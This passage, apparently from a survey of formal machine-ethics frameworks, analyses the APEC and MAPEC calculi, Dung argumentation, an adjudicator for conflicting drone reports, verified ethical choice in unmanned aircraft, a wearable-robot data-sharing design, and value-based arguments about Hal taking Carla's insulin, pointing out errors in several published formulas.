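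The mathematical examples use the levels more loosely, as stages of progress. In the Fermat example, Euler's proof for the exponent 3 is a first-level priority argument, although it does not compare the strength of arguments. The stages are also not in chronological order, since the second level includes a result from 1977 and the third is Lamé's failed attempt in 1847. The original meaning is more useful for moral arguments, because someone has to explain why safety outranks privacy.

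### Eight minutes at the care home

Daniel phones at three o'clock from the front gate, where he cannot see Ruth. She is in the garden and has not agreed to let him know this. The claim under discussion is that the robot should not tell him where she is. We assume that an injured resident's safety outranks her privacy.

| Time | Move | Is the claim active? |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | A: The robot declines to tell Daniel, because Ruth has not agreed. | Yes |
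| 15:04 | B: Ruth's wristband signals a fall. The staff are all on the top floor, so the robot should tell Daniel where she is. | No |
| 15:05 | C: A nurse says over the radio that the garden sprinklers come on at three every day, and that water sets off the fall sensor. | Yes |
| 15:07 | D: The cook says that the gardener switched off the sprinkler timer this morning. | No |
| 15:08 | E: The gardener says that he switched it on again after lunch. | Yes |

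At 15:04 the robot argues against its own earlier position, which APEC permits because one agent can be both prover and interpreter. B rebuts A, and the other three moves are undercuts. The nurse claims only that a signal from a wet wristband is no evidence of a fall, not that Ruth is well. The cook's report removes the reason to think that the sprinklers are running, and the gardener's removes the reason to think that the timer is off.

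Whether Ruth has fallen does not change after 15:04. The standard event calculus would describe her condition, whereas APEC describes what the robot has reason to think it should do about her.

### Formulas that differ from their explanations

The table follows the English definitions because the formulas often give different results. Initiates is the clearest case. Its explanation requires that nobody has attacked the argument *and* that the argument has adequate support. The formula reads

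Initiates(e, f, t₁): Happens(e, t₁) → ¬attack(e, t₁) ∪ support(e, t₁)

where ∪ evidently stands for "or". If the wristband were already signalling a fall when Daniel rang, the robot's argument would have support but also an unanswered counterargument. The formula lets it open a fluent, and the explanation does not.

The formula for ActiveAt has the same "or". If the robot added at 15:04 that privacy is on page three of the home's handbook, this extra support would keep the claim active even if nothing answered the alarm.

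Terminates has a less obvious fault. To express that no later argument defends the claim, the formula includes the condition

∄e₂, t₂ (Happens(e₂, t₂) → ¬attack(e*, t₁))

An implication is true whenever its first half is false. Any argument that nobody makes at t₂ therefore satisfies the implication, so "there is no such argument" is false, and no fluent ever terminates. Clipped contains the same construction. What the explanations require is

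attack(e*, t₁) ∧ ¬∃e₂ ∃t₂ > t₁ (Happens(e₂, t₂) ∧ e₂ defeats e*)

A further rule is supposed to keep a fluent active unless something has terminated it between t₁ and t₂, but its formula checks for an attack only at t₂. Half a minute after the cook speaks, no one is making an attack, so the claim would become active again by itself. The rule works if "attack(e*, t₂)" means that an earlier attack still stands at t₂, but elsewhere the expression marks when someone makes the attack. The general rule for Valid requires the fluent to have been active at every earlier moment, which would disqualify Wiles's proof because of its gap, but the worked example of Fermat's theorem checks only the last moment.

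The conditions for undermining and undercutting are swapped here, as they are in Almpani's thesis. The line below each condition has the right target, so a programmer can tell which was meant. In her model of the online olympiad problem, Almpani also writes "Terminates(e₇, f₃, t) → attack(e₇*, e₇)". This would let a program infer an attack from a termination, but not the reverse.

A programmer can correct all of these without changing the idea behind the calculus. Until somebody does, proving that a robot complies with the published formulas would not show that it behaves as the explanations describe.

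### One framework for each moment

Dung's frameworks do not represent time, but a timeline gives one framework for each time t. Let AFₜ = (ARₜ, attacksₜ), where ARₜ contains every argument anyone has put forward by time t, and attacksₜ contains the successful attacks among those arguments. Each move at the care home then adds one argument and at most one attack to the framework.

| Time | Attacks | Grounded extension | Is A accepted? |
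|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | None | {A} | Yes |
| 15:04 | B → A | {B} | No |
| 15:05 | C → B → A | {A, C} | Yes |
| 15:07 | D → C → B → A | {B, D} | No |
| 15:08 | E → D → C → B → A | {A, C, E} | Yes |

The last column matches APEC's verdicts at every step, and the match holds for chains of any length. Suppose a dispute consists of arguments a₀, a₁, …, aₙ in chronological order, each attacking only the one before it. Nothing attacks aₙ, so it belongs to the grounded extension. It defends aₙ₋₂, which defends aₙ₋₄, and so on. If n is even, the series reaches a₀, and the claim is accepted. If n is odd, the series ends at a₁, which attacks a₀ and keeps it out of the extension. In APEC's terms, the supporter makes the even-numbered moves, so every counterargument has a reply exactly when the supporter has moved last, which means n is even.

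Supporting moves need separate treatment because Dung's frameworks have no support relation. When an agent elaborates an argument, we can replace the original with a larger argument that includes the new steps. An equivalent argument with a different warrant needs to be represented separately, since an undercut that works against one warrant may not affect the other.

### Spare replies and last words

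APEC and the grounded extension no longer agree when a counterargument has more than one reply. Suppose that at 15:06 a camera shows Ruth sitting on her bench. This gives the robot argument F, which attacks B, as C does. A minute later the cook's counterargument D defeats C, but F is undefeated and still attacks B, so the grounded extension is {A, D, F} and A remains accepted. In APEC, the claim is inactive because D has no reply, even though the robot no longer needs C.

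APEC's condition has to require a reply that itself survives, as the grounded extension does. Counting only counterarguments to the claim itself would not fix the condition. D would no longer matter, so the claim would rightly stay active, but the same change gives the wrong answer in the original timeline. At 15:07, the only counterargument to the claim itself is B, which has a reply, C, so the claim would be active even though the cook has just defeated C.

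Mutual rebuttal causes a worse disagreement. Suppose there is no alarm. At 15:02 Daniel explains that he is leaving the country for a year and wants to say goodbye to his aunt. His argument, G, is that a robot should help relatives say goodbye, so it should tell him where she is. The home has never ranked farewells against privacy, so A and G attack each other. At 15:03 the robot repeats A.

APEC's definition of rebuttal requires only that one claim be equivalent to the negation of the other (⊢ β ↔ ¬c), so rebuttal is symmetrical. The repeated A is therefore a later argument that rebuts G, and the definition of ActiveAt does not require a reply to be new. The claim is active at 15:03, becomes inactive at 15:04 if Daniel repeats himself, and becomes active again at 15:05 if the robot does. This gives the advantage to whoever spoke last, which will usually be the robot because it does not get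 tired.

In the Dung framework, repeating an argument changes nothing. From 15:02 onwards, A and G attack each other, and the grounded extension is empty. It would still be empty if we treated the second A as a separate argument, because G would attack that one too. In APEC, an attack counts only against what somebody has already said, whereas Dung's framework doesn't consider when arguments are made.

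The dialogue game for grounded semantics restricts the proponent's replies so that the proponent cannot win by repeating an argument, and APEC could adopt the same rules. Mathematicians hardly need such rules, because repeating a proof does not convince anyone who has objected to it.

Daniel's second request gives the robot no further evidence, but repetition sometimes does add evidence. Almpani uses APEC to model a well-known puzzle in which Peggy wants to convince Victor that she knows the word that opens a door in a ring-shaped cave, without telling him the word. She enters by one of two paths, and he then calls out the path by which she must return. If she does not know the word, she succeeds only when he happens to name the path she took, so her chance of succeeding ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Each successful repetition therefore gives Victor more evidence that she knows the word.

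### Acting before the dispute ends

Mathematicians worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for 358 years. Ruth may be lying on the grass. APEC has no deadline for replies and no rule for acting while a dispute is open.

The robot cannot use Terminates or Valid at 15:04, because Terminates depends on whether anyone will answer the alarm later, and Valid depends on Terminates. It can evaluate ActiveAt from what it has heard so far, but that verdict changes four times in eight minutes. If the robot must decide by 15:06, it keeps quiet, and if it must decide by 15:07:30, it tells Daniel. Whoever sets the deadline therefore has some influence over what the robot does, and should set it according to how much harm waiting would do. A head injury needs a shorter deadline than Daniel's farewell, which can wait until his taxi comes.

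If the robot acted on whichever claim is active at each moment, it would tell Daniel at 15:04 and learn a minute later that it had a good reason not to. Since it can still tell him later but can't undo telling him, it has a reason to wait, but only if waiting does little harm.

A claim's inactivity also does not establish its opposite. At 15:04 the robot has a positive reason to tell Daniel, because B is accepted. After mutual rebuttal, it has no accepted argument for or against telling him. A default such as "when in doubt, keep information private" would settle the question, but the modeller has to supply it.

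The more serious difficulty is that the right action depends on the strength of the evidence, which ActiveAt cannot represent. Let p be the probability that Ruth has really fallen, H the harm of leaving an injured resident without help, and K the harm of telling Daniel against her wishes. If those were the only considerations, the robot should tell him when pH > K. If H is a hundred times K, a probability of just over one in a hundred is enough. The nurse's remark about sprinklers may well reduce p to one in ten, far above that threshold, yet it defeats B completely and makes the claim for silence active again.

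A defender of argumentation can answer that we left out an argument: "Even a small chance of a fall is reason enough to send someone." What the nurse said about sprinklers doesn't defeat it, and it would still attack A. That is right, but the modeller has to think of this argument in advance and decide how small a chance can be ignored. The argument also suggests asking the nurse to go downstairs and look, which is better than either plan under discussion.

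Almpani and colleagues mention linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true at successive moments, as a way to specify what an agent should decide and when. It could express the rule that, within three minutes of an alarm, the robot must have sent a member of staff or told somebody who can help, though their paper does not give such a formula.

### An adjudicator for conflicting reports

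In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) continue from where APEC stops. They assume that an agent will receive incompatible reports from other agents and will sometimes have to decide "before long" what is ethically permissible. Their solution is an adjudicator, a program that weighs the reports as they arrive and recommends a course of action to people.

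In their scenario, a NATO squad hears that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians, and wants to know whether it may destroy the building. There may be civilians inside. The adjudicator applies the Doctrine of Double Effect, a principle from the just war tradition that sometimes permits acts with harmful side effects. The act must not be forbidden in itself, and its good effects must outweigh the bad by some margin. The agent must intend only the good effects, must not intend the bad ones, and must not use the bad ones as a means. Only the comparison of good and bad effects depends on who is in the building. Bringsjord and colleagues write it with an adapted event calculus:

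Σ_{y=t+1}^{H} ( Σ_{f∈I} μ(f, y) − Σ_{f∈T} μ(f, y) ) > γ

The set I contains the fluents that the act would initiate, T contains those it would terminate, μ(f, y) is the value of fluent f at time y, and γ is the margin. Fluents are again states of the world, as they were for Kowalski and Sergot. H is a horizon here, limiting how far ahead the adjudicator counts consequences, not how long it may deliberate.

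The adjudicator's belief in a proposition φ has one of four strengths:

1. At least one other agent believes φ.
2. It is also more reasonable to believe φ than to withhold judgement.
3. It is also more reasonable to believe φ than to believe ¬φ.
4. Every agent believes φ.

Other things being equal, a belief is more reasonable if more agents hold it. The proposition in question is that destroying the building fails the comparison of effects.

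| Time | New report | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside. | 3 |
| t₂ | A low-altitude drone with a software fault reports that someone is both inside and not inside. The adjudicator takes it to be withholding judgement. | 2 |
| t₃ | Radar that sees through walls detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. | 1 |
| t₄ | The squad repairs the low-altitude drone, which sees through a window that the men are civilians with a car engine. | 3 |

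At t₄ the adjudicator concludes that the Doctrine of Double Effect does not permit the squad to destroy the building.

This method avoids two of APEC's difficulties. It gives a graded answer at every moment, even when a source contradicts itself. The adjudicator also counts the agents on each side, so an agent gains nothing by having the last word or repeating itself.

Counting agents also has drawbacks. Both drones count against destroying the building, but their reports contradict each other. The first detects nobody, so an attack would achieve nothing, while the repaired drone sees civilians, whom an attack would kill. If we treat the reports as arguments and assume that seeing people is better evidence than failing to detect them, the radar's and the repaired drone's reports both defeat the first drone's. If a view through the window is also better evidence than radar, the repaired drone's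 report defeats the radar's, and the grounded extension contains only the repaired drone's report. The verdict at t₄ is the same, but it now rests on one undefeated report instead of two contradictory ones.

The difference could have led to deaths at t₃. With only the first drone and the radar to compare, and under the same assumption about evidence, the grounded extension contains the argument for destroying the building. The adjudicator's belief that the building fails the test has strength 1, and by the same definitions so does the opposite belief. The more cautious result is better here because the radar operator was wrong. But Bringsjord and colleagues do not state how strong a belief must be for action, so a commander deciding at t₃ would have had no clear advice.

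The strength at t₂ does not seem to follow from the definitions. One drone believes the proposition and the other withholds judgement, so belief and withholding are tied. If a tie is not enough for strength 2, the result should be 1. If a tie is enough, the belief also meets the condition for strength 3, because nobody yet believes the opposite. The value at t₃ makes sense only if ties are not enough, which suggests that the value at t₂ should be 1 as well.

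Bringsjord and colleagues expect critics to cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, by which a procedure for combining individual preferences into group preferences can meet certain reasonable conditions only if one person is a dictator. They reply that their agents send arguments, not only preferences, and that the adjudicator resembles a "philosopher king" who weighs those arguments. They also criticise Dung's approach for ignoring what is inside an argument. But the four strengths depend on how many agents believe something, not on how good their arguments are, so in this scenario the adjudicator uses the arguments less than the reply to Arrow requires.

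They implemented part of the reasoning in ShadowProver, a theorem prover, and assumed that the drones could interpret what they see. The prover took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds for each of the four reports, which would be fast enough for Ruth. Such speed is not guaranteed in general, because their logic includes first-order logic. Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can decide for every first-order formula whether it is provable, so a search for a proof may never end. Computing the grounded extension of a finite framework takes at most as many rounds as the framework has arguments, but somebody must first construct the arguments, and that may require the same kind of search. A robot that reasons in this way needs a time limit on its own reasoning as well as on other people's replies, and a rule for what to do when either runs out.

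## Choosing the least bad option: ranked principles and wearable robots

A robot that has run out of time must still act, and every option left may break a principle it ought to follow. MAPEC ranks principles by how bad it is to violate them, then ranks the options by which principles they violate. Almpani and colleagues adapted this part of the calculus from *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), which dealt with unmanned aircraft. The aircraft version works better, because MAPEC's formulas, as printed, can rank the worse of two options higher.

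### An aircraft with nowhere good to land

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate the two definitions underlying the 2016 work. An abstract ethical principle, written Eφ, means the agent considers it unethical to allow or cause ¬φ. An ethical policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of such principles and ≥ ranks them, possibly with ties. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no worse than violating φ₂, so the "greater" principle is the less important one. MAPEC's Definition 2 has the same form and direction, with ethical events e in place of Eφ.

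The same four researchers, including Dennis and Fisher, had already tried out the idea in 2013. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, they built three test cases after talking to a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an unmanned aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. A planner, a separate program that generates routes, returns three options and labels each with the concerns it risks violating. Violating a higher-ranked concern is worse.

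| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, puts the 2016 rule for comparing plans into plain words. One plan is worse than another in any of these cases:

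- It violates a concern and the other plan violates none.
- Once we set aside the concerns that both plans violate, its worst remaining violation is more serious than the other plan's.
- The worst remaining violations are equally serious, but it violates more concerns.

Three comparisons then rank the landing sites.

1. **Road and power lines.** Both put infrastructure at risk and break the low-flying rule, so these violations drop out. The road has none left, while the field with power lines still has those of ranks 3 and 1. The road is better.
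2. **Road and people.** Only the low-flying rule drops out. The road's worst remaining violation has rank 4 and the other field's has rank 5, so the road is better.
3. **Power lines and people.** The low-flying rule drops out again, which leaves ranks 4, 3 and 1 against rank 5. The power lines are better, despite three violations against one.

The aircraft lands on the road. If a lorry turned onto the road, it would choose the power lines.

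In another case, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff who has strayed too close, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. It turns left. The policy plays no part in normal flight, when the agent follows ordinary plans that obey the Rules of the Air. The agent asks the planner for other plans only if the ordinary ones fail or none applies.

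### When one grave violation outweighs many

The rule would choose the field with power lines over the field with people even if landing among the power lines involved thirty lesser violations, because it counts violations only when the worst ones are equally serious. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the order of words in a dictionary, where later letters cannot outweigh the first.

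Adding up the ranks gives a different result. The road scores 6, the people 7 and the power lines 10, so if the road were unavailable, the aircraft would land among the people. But the ranks are meant only as an order, not as amounts. If each rank instead has twice the weight of the one below it (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), the totals are 10 for the road, 15 for the power lines and 18 for the people, which is the order that the ranking gives. This always works if each rank has only one principle, because each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones.

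A designer who adopts the ranking therefore claims that each concern matters more than all the lower ones combined. Most people would accept this about hitting a person, at least if everything else on the list is property or procedure. It is harder to accept further down the list, where the low-flying rule outranks damage to the aircraft. Under that ranking, the agent should let hail destroy its engine rather than descend to 490 feet over an empty moor.

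Probabilities make the claim harder to accept. Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. If the planner labels both a field with one walker at the far end and a field with a school sports day as a risk to people, that concern can't distinguish them, and the aircraft may choose the field with the sports day because the walker's field has a shed in it. The planner could ignore risks below some threshold, but then the threshold, which is not part of the policy, would decide many of the hard cases.

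Lexical priority is safest when violations of the same principle are about equally likely and equally serious, and when lesser harms cannot lead to greater ones. The power line example may not meet the last condition, because if the lines supply a hospital, landing on them could kill more people than landing in the other field. In the care home, a robot that ranks safety above privacy would get help to Ruth when she is unconscious, but without a threshold it would also tell Daniel where she is even if she only had a splinter.

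Counting violations has a separate weakness, because the count depends on how the designer divides up the principles. Suppose a designer replaces "do not damage airport hardware" with two principles of the same rank, one for lights and one for signs. A plan that hits a light and a sign then has two violations instead of one, although it does the same damage.

### What the model checker proved

In model checking, a program examines every possible run of a model and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. Dennis and colleagues used it on their remaining case, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

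- turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule (2);
- return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (4);
- make an emergency landing, which breaks the low-flying rule (2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) or an aircraft (4).

In the example run, the agent turns left, the intruder matches the turn, and the agent returns to base. For the verification, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so that any plan might succeed or fail. The checker confirmed four properties, one for each concern φ, of the form

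□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

Here □ means "always from now on", B means "the agent believes", and L lists φ and other concerns at least as serious. If the chosen plan violates φ, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates something in L. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These four properties are weaker than the ranking. Suppose the left turn has failed and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing over returning to base. Returning to base also risks a collision with an aircraft, which is on all four lists, so every property still holds even though the emergency landing needlessly violates two more concerns. Dennis and colleagues mention that further properties of this kind could establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

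Dennis and colleagues make that stronger claim in their 2016 work, where they report a formal verification that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". According to Dennis, they varied the aircraft example by changing which concerns the plans violated, which plans were available, and whether the plans succeeded. Dennis and Fisher describe a landing case with a simpler policy that ranks harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, the aircraft and property. The case also adds an empty field, where landing violates nothing. The checker went through every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available.

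Because the proof covers only what the planner does "to the best of its beliefs", it still holds if the planner overlooks a walker who is in danger.

A proof that the agent follows its policy also leaves open whether the policy is right. The people affected could be asked to approve the policy, but Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home for which approval would probably not have been enough. It followed the Doctrine of Double Effect, like the adjudicator in the hospital example. If a fire broke out at night, it should have turned on the lights and evacuated the house. The designers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because of the electricity used, and 10 to people being safe. But the doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. People needed the lights to see their way out, so having the lights on counted as a bad effect used to achieve safety, and the house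 did not evacuate them.

Each entry in this model looks sensible, and the residents could easily have approved them all. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. Taken literally, their simplified model also needs another change, because the doctrine requires an intended consequence of positive value. Safety is the only consequence with a positive value, and the model does not list it as the intended consequence of any action.

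### MAPEC's version of the ranking

MAPEC calls the options scenarios. In Definition 4, each scenario Lᵢ has a set Vᵢ of ethical events, and an operation called Higher selects the top members of a set:

Higher(V) = {e ∈ V : e ≥ eₙ for every eₙ ∈ V}

Scenario Lᵢ is more ethical than Lⱼ, written Lᵢ ≻ Lⱼ, if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Vᵢ = ∅ and Vⱼ ≠ ∅.
2. e₁ ≥ e₂ for every e₁ ∈ Higher(Vⱼ \ Vᵢ) and every e₂ ∈ Higher(Vᵢ \ Vⱼ).
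3. e₁ = e₂ for every such e₁ and e₂, and |Higher(Vⱼ \ Vᵢ)| < |Higher(Vᵢ \ Vⱼ)|.

The set Vⱼ \ Vᵢ contains whatever is in Vⱼ but not in Vᵢ, and the vertical bars give the number of members. The conditions clearly correspond to the three cases in Dennis's summary, but it is unclear what V contains. The formula for V includes only events that a supporter uses to defend a principle, but the sentence introducing it also mentions violations, and the explanation of condition 3 is about which scenario violates fewer principles. The table shows which scenario is preferred under each condition on either reading, taking e₁ ≥ e₂ to mean that e₁ is at least as important as e₂.

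| Condition | If V lists violated principles | If V lists supported principles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The one that violates nothing | The one that supports nothing |
| 2 | The one whose worst violation is less serious | The one whose top principle is less important |
| 3 | The one with more of the worst violations | The one that supports more of the top principles |

Neither reading makes sense of all three conditions. Treating V as a set of violations needs fewer corrections and agrees with the aircraft work, but it means the inequality in condition 3 is the wrong way round.

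Another problem is that Definition 2 gives ≥ the opposite direction from the table. If e₁ ≥ e₂ means that violating e₁ is no worse than violating e₂, Higher selects the *least* important principles. For the field with power lines, it would select damage to the aircraft and leave out the critical infrastructure. Almpani and colleagues explain that a higher set contains the more important events, so they must intend the opposite of Definition 2.

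Condition 2 also needs a strict inequality. As printed, it makes two scenarios each more ethical than the other when their worst violations are equally serious. The same happens when one scenario's violations include all of the other's. The field with power lines violates everything the road violates, so the road has no violations left to compare. A statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true, so condition 2 holds in both directions.

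The special event e₀ could solve this. Dennis and Fisher include in every policy a principle Eφ₀ that is "vacuously satisfied", meaning that nothing can violate it. They set Eφ₀ > Eφ for every other principle, which makes Eφ₀ the least serious in their ordering. If Eφ₀ stands in for an empty remainder, the road correctly beats the power lines. MAPEC has e > e₀ instead, which would make having no violations the worst result.

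The two papers also explain e₀ differently. Dennis and Fisher say it is always worse to allow an unethical situation to occur, while Almpani and colleagues say it is always worse "to do nothing and permit" one. The second wording could suggest that e₀ represents inaction, but inaction is often right, as when Daniel asks where Ruth is and she has not agreed to let him know.

A corrected version is short. Let V be the set of principles that a scenario violates, and let Worst(V) contain its most serious members, or only e₀ if V is empty. Then Lᵢ ≻ Lⱼ in either of these cases:

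- The members of Worst(Vⱼ \ Vᵢ) are strictly more serious than those of Worst(Vᵢ \ Vⱼ).
- They are equally serious, and |Worst(Vᵢ \ Vⱼ)| < |Worst(Vⱼ \ Vᵢ)|.

Condition 1 no longer needs a separate line, because e₀ covers it. This version ranks the landing sites correctly, but it does not give the "complete order over scenarios" that Almpani and colleagues want. In a complete order, two plans that tie with the same plan must also tie with each other. Suppose that breaking a fence and breaking a greenhouse are equally serious and that scratching the aircraft matters less. One plan breaks the fence, another breaks the greenhouse, and a third breaks the fence and scratches the aircraft. The greenhouse plan ties with both others, yet the first plan is better than the third.

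The 2013 ordering avoids this problem because it continues down the ranks when the numbers of top-ranked violations are equal. The greenhouse plan then beats the plan with the scratch. However, one clause of the 2013 paper's definition compares a plan's violations with themselves, where it must mean the other plan's. The program listing for the brake failure also reverses the ranks in the text, giving 4 to the agent's own aircraft and 1 to the manned aircraft, so an agent that combined this listing with the paper's definition would drive straight at the manned aircraft.

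MAPEC ends with a test of whether an agent's decisions are ethical. Whenever the agent selects a scenario, all the others must rank lower. If the two best scenarios tie, no choice passes. The test should require only that no other scenario ranks higher.

The corrected ranking doesn't use arguments. It needs a list of what each scenario violates and an order of seriousness set by the designer. In the aircraft work, a principle stays in force when the agent violates it. Dennis and colleagues contrast this with contrary-to-duty obligations, which are not all in force at once. Their framework therefore separates principles from the record of violations, as the night porter's case required. The confusion about V may have arisen because MAPEC puts this framework into a calculus where violations are counterarguments. Arguments could still help settle which principles apply and how to rank them,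 which is the role of priority arguments in APEC.

### WeaRED

The wearable robot in Almpani's thesis supports its user in daily life and collects data such as heart rate and muscle movement. Her system for this robot, WeaRED (Wearable Robots' Ethics of Data), is meant to use MAPEC to determine who may see these data.

Her principles are informed consent, privacy and safety. The corresponding ethical events are sharing data with consent (e₁), not sharing data (e₂) and sharing data without consent (e₃). She ranks e₁ and e₂ equally and places both above e₃. Here "above" has to mean "better", because under Definition 2 the ranking would make a failure to share data without consent the gravest violation of the three.

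The decision depends on three further things:

- **Who might receive the data:** a doctor, a relative, a coworker or a stranger, in that order of preference.
- **The user's condition:** regular, of middle risk, or dangerous.
- **The context:** visiting the hospital, going to work, staying at home or going outside.

Almpani labels the three conditions t₁, t₂ and t₃, although they describe the user's health and not the time.

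She wrote a prototype in PSOA RuleML, a logic-based programming language. The program treats the user's condition as regular unless the health data indicate an emergency. Her sample code covers sharing data with coworkers. When the user's condition is regular, the robot either may not share the data at all or needs the user's consent. In an emergency, it may share them without consent if no better recipient, such as a doctor or a relative, is available.

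Suppose Nadia wears the robot at her office. In the morning, a colleague asks it for her heart readings out of curiosity. Nadia's condition is regular and she has not consented, so the robot keeps the readings private. In the afternoon, she collapses and cannot consent. The robot cannot reach a doctor or a relative, but the colleague is beside her, so it gives him the data he needs to help. If a courier had been the only person there, the robot would have given the data to the courier.

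Almpani adds that programmers should take the user's preferences into account. Nadia may well prefer her colleagues to know about her heart condition before her brother does. Overlapping contexts are another problem. If Nadia is a nurse, having the robot checked at her own hospital puts her in two contexts at once. Almpani and colleagues want an agent to consider the rules from every context. The 2013 aircraft agent is in only one context at a time, and Dennis and colleagues warn that overlapping contexts may leave some principles with no ranking between them.

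The user has a right to withdraw consent after recovering, which gives the robot a duty that arises only after an emergency. Deontic logic can express such a duty better than a ranking of options, which does not express it. *Supporting Ethical Decisions in Wearable Technology with Deontic Logic* (Zafeirakopoulos, Almpani and Stefaneas, 2022) gives a small introductory application of this logic to wearable devices.

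WeaRED uses MAPEC's idea that priorities depend on context, but it does not appear to run the calculus. Nadia's case needs only a test for emergencies and an ordered list of recipients. None of the rules that Almpani explains requires an attack between arguments, the operation Higher or a count of violations. The design is closer to the aircraft agent's, in that the robot follows its regular rules while they apply and otherwise looks for the least unethical alternative.

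Almpani reports no test of WeaRED, either with users or with a model checker. She does plan to use queries to test the accuracy and reliability of other programs in the same chapter, which apply medical device regulations. Checking WeaRED would not take much more work, since four contexts, three conditions, the presence or absence of consent and the sixteen possible combinations of available recipients make 384 cases. A program could confirm that the robot never shares data without consent in a regular condition, and never chooses a stranger when it can reach a doctor. This check would not show whether a loose sensor might look like a heart attack, in which case the robot would needlessly give Nadia's medical data to a colleague and could not take them back.

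## Breaking a rule for a reason: arguments from values

The aircraft and the wearable robot follow rankings of principles that their designers wrote down, and neither system contains a reason for its ranking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, instead rank values such as life and freedom, and use them to build arguments for and against particular actions. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that serious moral reasoning starts from the details of a situation and produces rules. Someone who reasons this way may find that an existing rule does not suit the case.

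The example comes from a debate between two legal scholars, Coleman and Christie. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will soon die without some. Carla, also a diabetic, has insulin at home. She will need it herself later, and Hal has no permission to enter her house. Coleman thinks that Hal may take the insulin but must compensate her. Christie replies that even a penniless Hal may take it, because nobody should die of poverty, and concludes that Hal has no duty to pay even when he can.

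### A scheme for arguing about action

The philosopher Douglas Walton described a common pattern of practical reasoning: G is my goal, action A is enough to achieve G, so I should do A. If two actions would both achieve G, this pattern gives no reason to choose one over the other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore divide Walton's goal into a result, a goal and a value.

| Part of the argument | In Hal's case |
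|---|---|
| In circumstances R | Hal has no insulin and Carla has some |
| we should perform action A, | Hal takes Carla's insulin |
| which brings about new circumstances S, | Hal has insulin and Carla has none |
| which realise goal G | Hal stays alive |
| and promote value V | Hal's life |

The new circumstances include things Hal does not want, such as Carla's empty fridge. The goal is the feature of those circumstances that he acts to bring about, and the value explains why he wants it. In a negative version of the scheme, the reason for an action is that it avoids circumstances that would demote a value.

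Arguments of this form are defeasible, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions that an opponent can ask about them. The questions fall roughly into these groups:

| What the question challenges | An example |
|---|---|
| The circumstances | Has Hal really lost his insulin? |
| The steps from action to result, goal and value | Will Carla's type of insulin keep him alive? |
| The lack of alternatives | Could he reach a hospital in time? |
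| The side effects | Will Carla die without her insulin? |
| The opportunities lost | Does taking it prevent him from doing something else of value? |
| Whether the plan is possible | Can he get into the house? |
| The value itself | Is this a legitimate value to promote? |
| Other people's part in the plan | If the plan needs Carla to buy more, will she? |

An unfavourable answer to a question becomes an attack on the argument. If Hal's insulin is in his other coat, the answer undermines his argument. If Carla will die without the insulin, that is a new argument for Hal to leave it alone, and it rebuts the first. A modeller can use the questions as a checklist for finding attacks.

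### A transition system for Hal and Carla

The outcome of Hal taking the insulin depends partly on Carla. To represent this, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an action-based alternating transition system, a structure that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek introduced for modelling several agents at once. It has a set of states Q, a set of agents, and a set of actions for each agent. A joint action j consists of one simultaneous action by each agent, whether or not they cooperate. The function τ(q, j) gives the state that follows when the agents perform j in state q.

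Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a set of values and a function δ(q, q′, v), which returns + if the move from q to q′ promotes value v, − if it demotes v, and = if it does neither.

Three digits show whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. Someone with the code 011 has no insulin but has money and is alive. Each person has two values at stake. They lose "life" by dying and "freedom", meaning the ability to act, by running out of money. The table shows part of the system, with Hal's code before Carla's.

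| State | Joint action | Next state | Value demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: 001, 101 | Both do nothing | q₅: 000, 101 | Hal's life |
| q₀: 001, 101 | Hal takes the insulin | q₄: 101, 001 | None |
| q₄: 101, 001 | Both do nothing | q₁₂: 101, 000 | Carla's life |
| q₂: 011, 101 | Both do nothing | q₉: 010, 101 | Hal's life |
| q₂: 011, 101 | Hal takes the insulin | q₈: 111, 001 | None |
| q₈: 111, 001 | Both do nothing | q₁₅: 111, 000 | Carla's life |
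| q₈: 111, 001 | Hal compensates Carla | q₁₄: 101, 101 | Hal's freedom |

Compensating Carla here means buying insulin and giving it to her. If neither has money (q₀), somebody dies whatever Hal does. If only Hal has money (q₂), both can survive, but he must spend his money. In the full model's two other starting states, Carla has money and could buy a replacement herself. Hal has money in q₃ but not in q₁.

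Each entry in the last column gives someone an argument. From the first row, for instance, Hal can argue that he should take the insulin to avoid dying.

### When an attack succeeds

An earlier treatment of the case has only four arguments and two values, which makes it easier to compute. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, extends Dung's pair (AR, attacks) to

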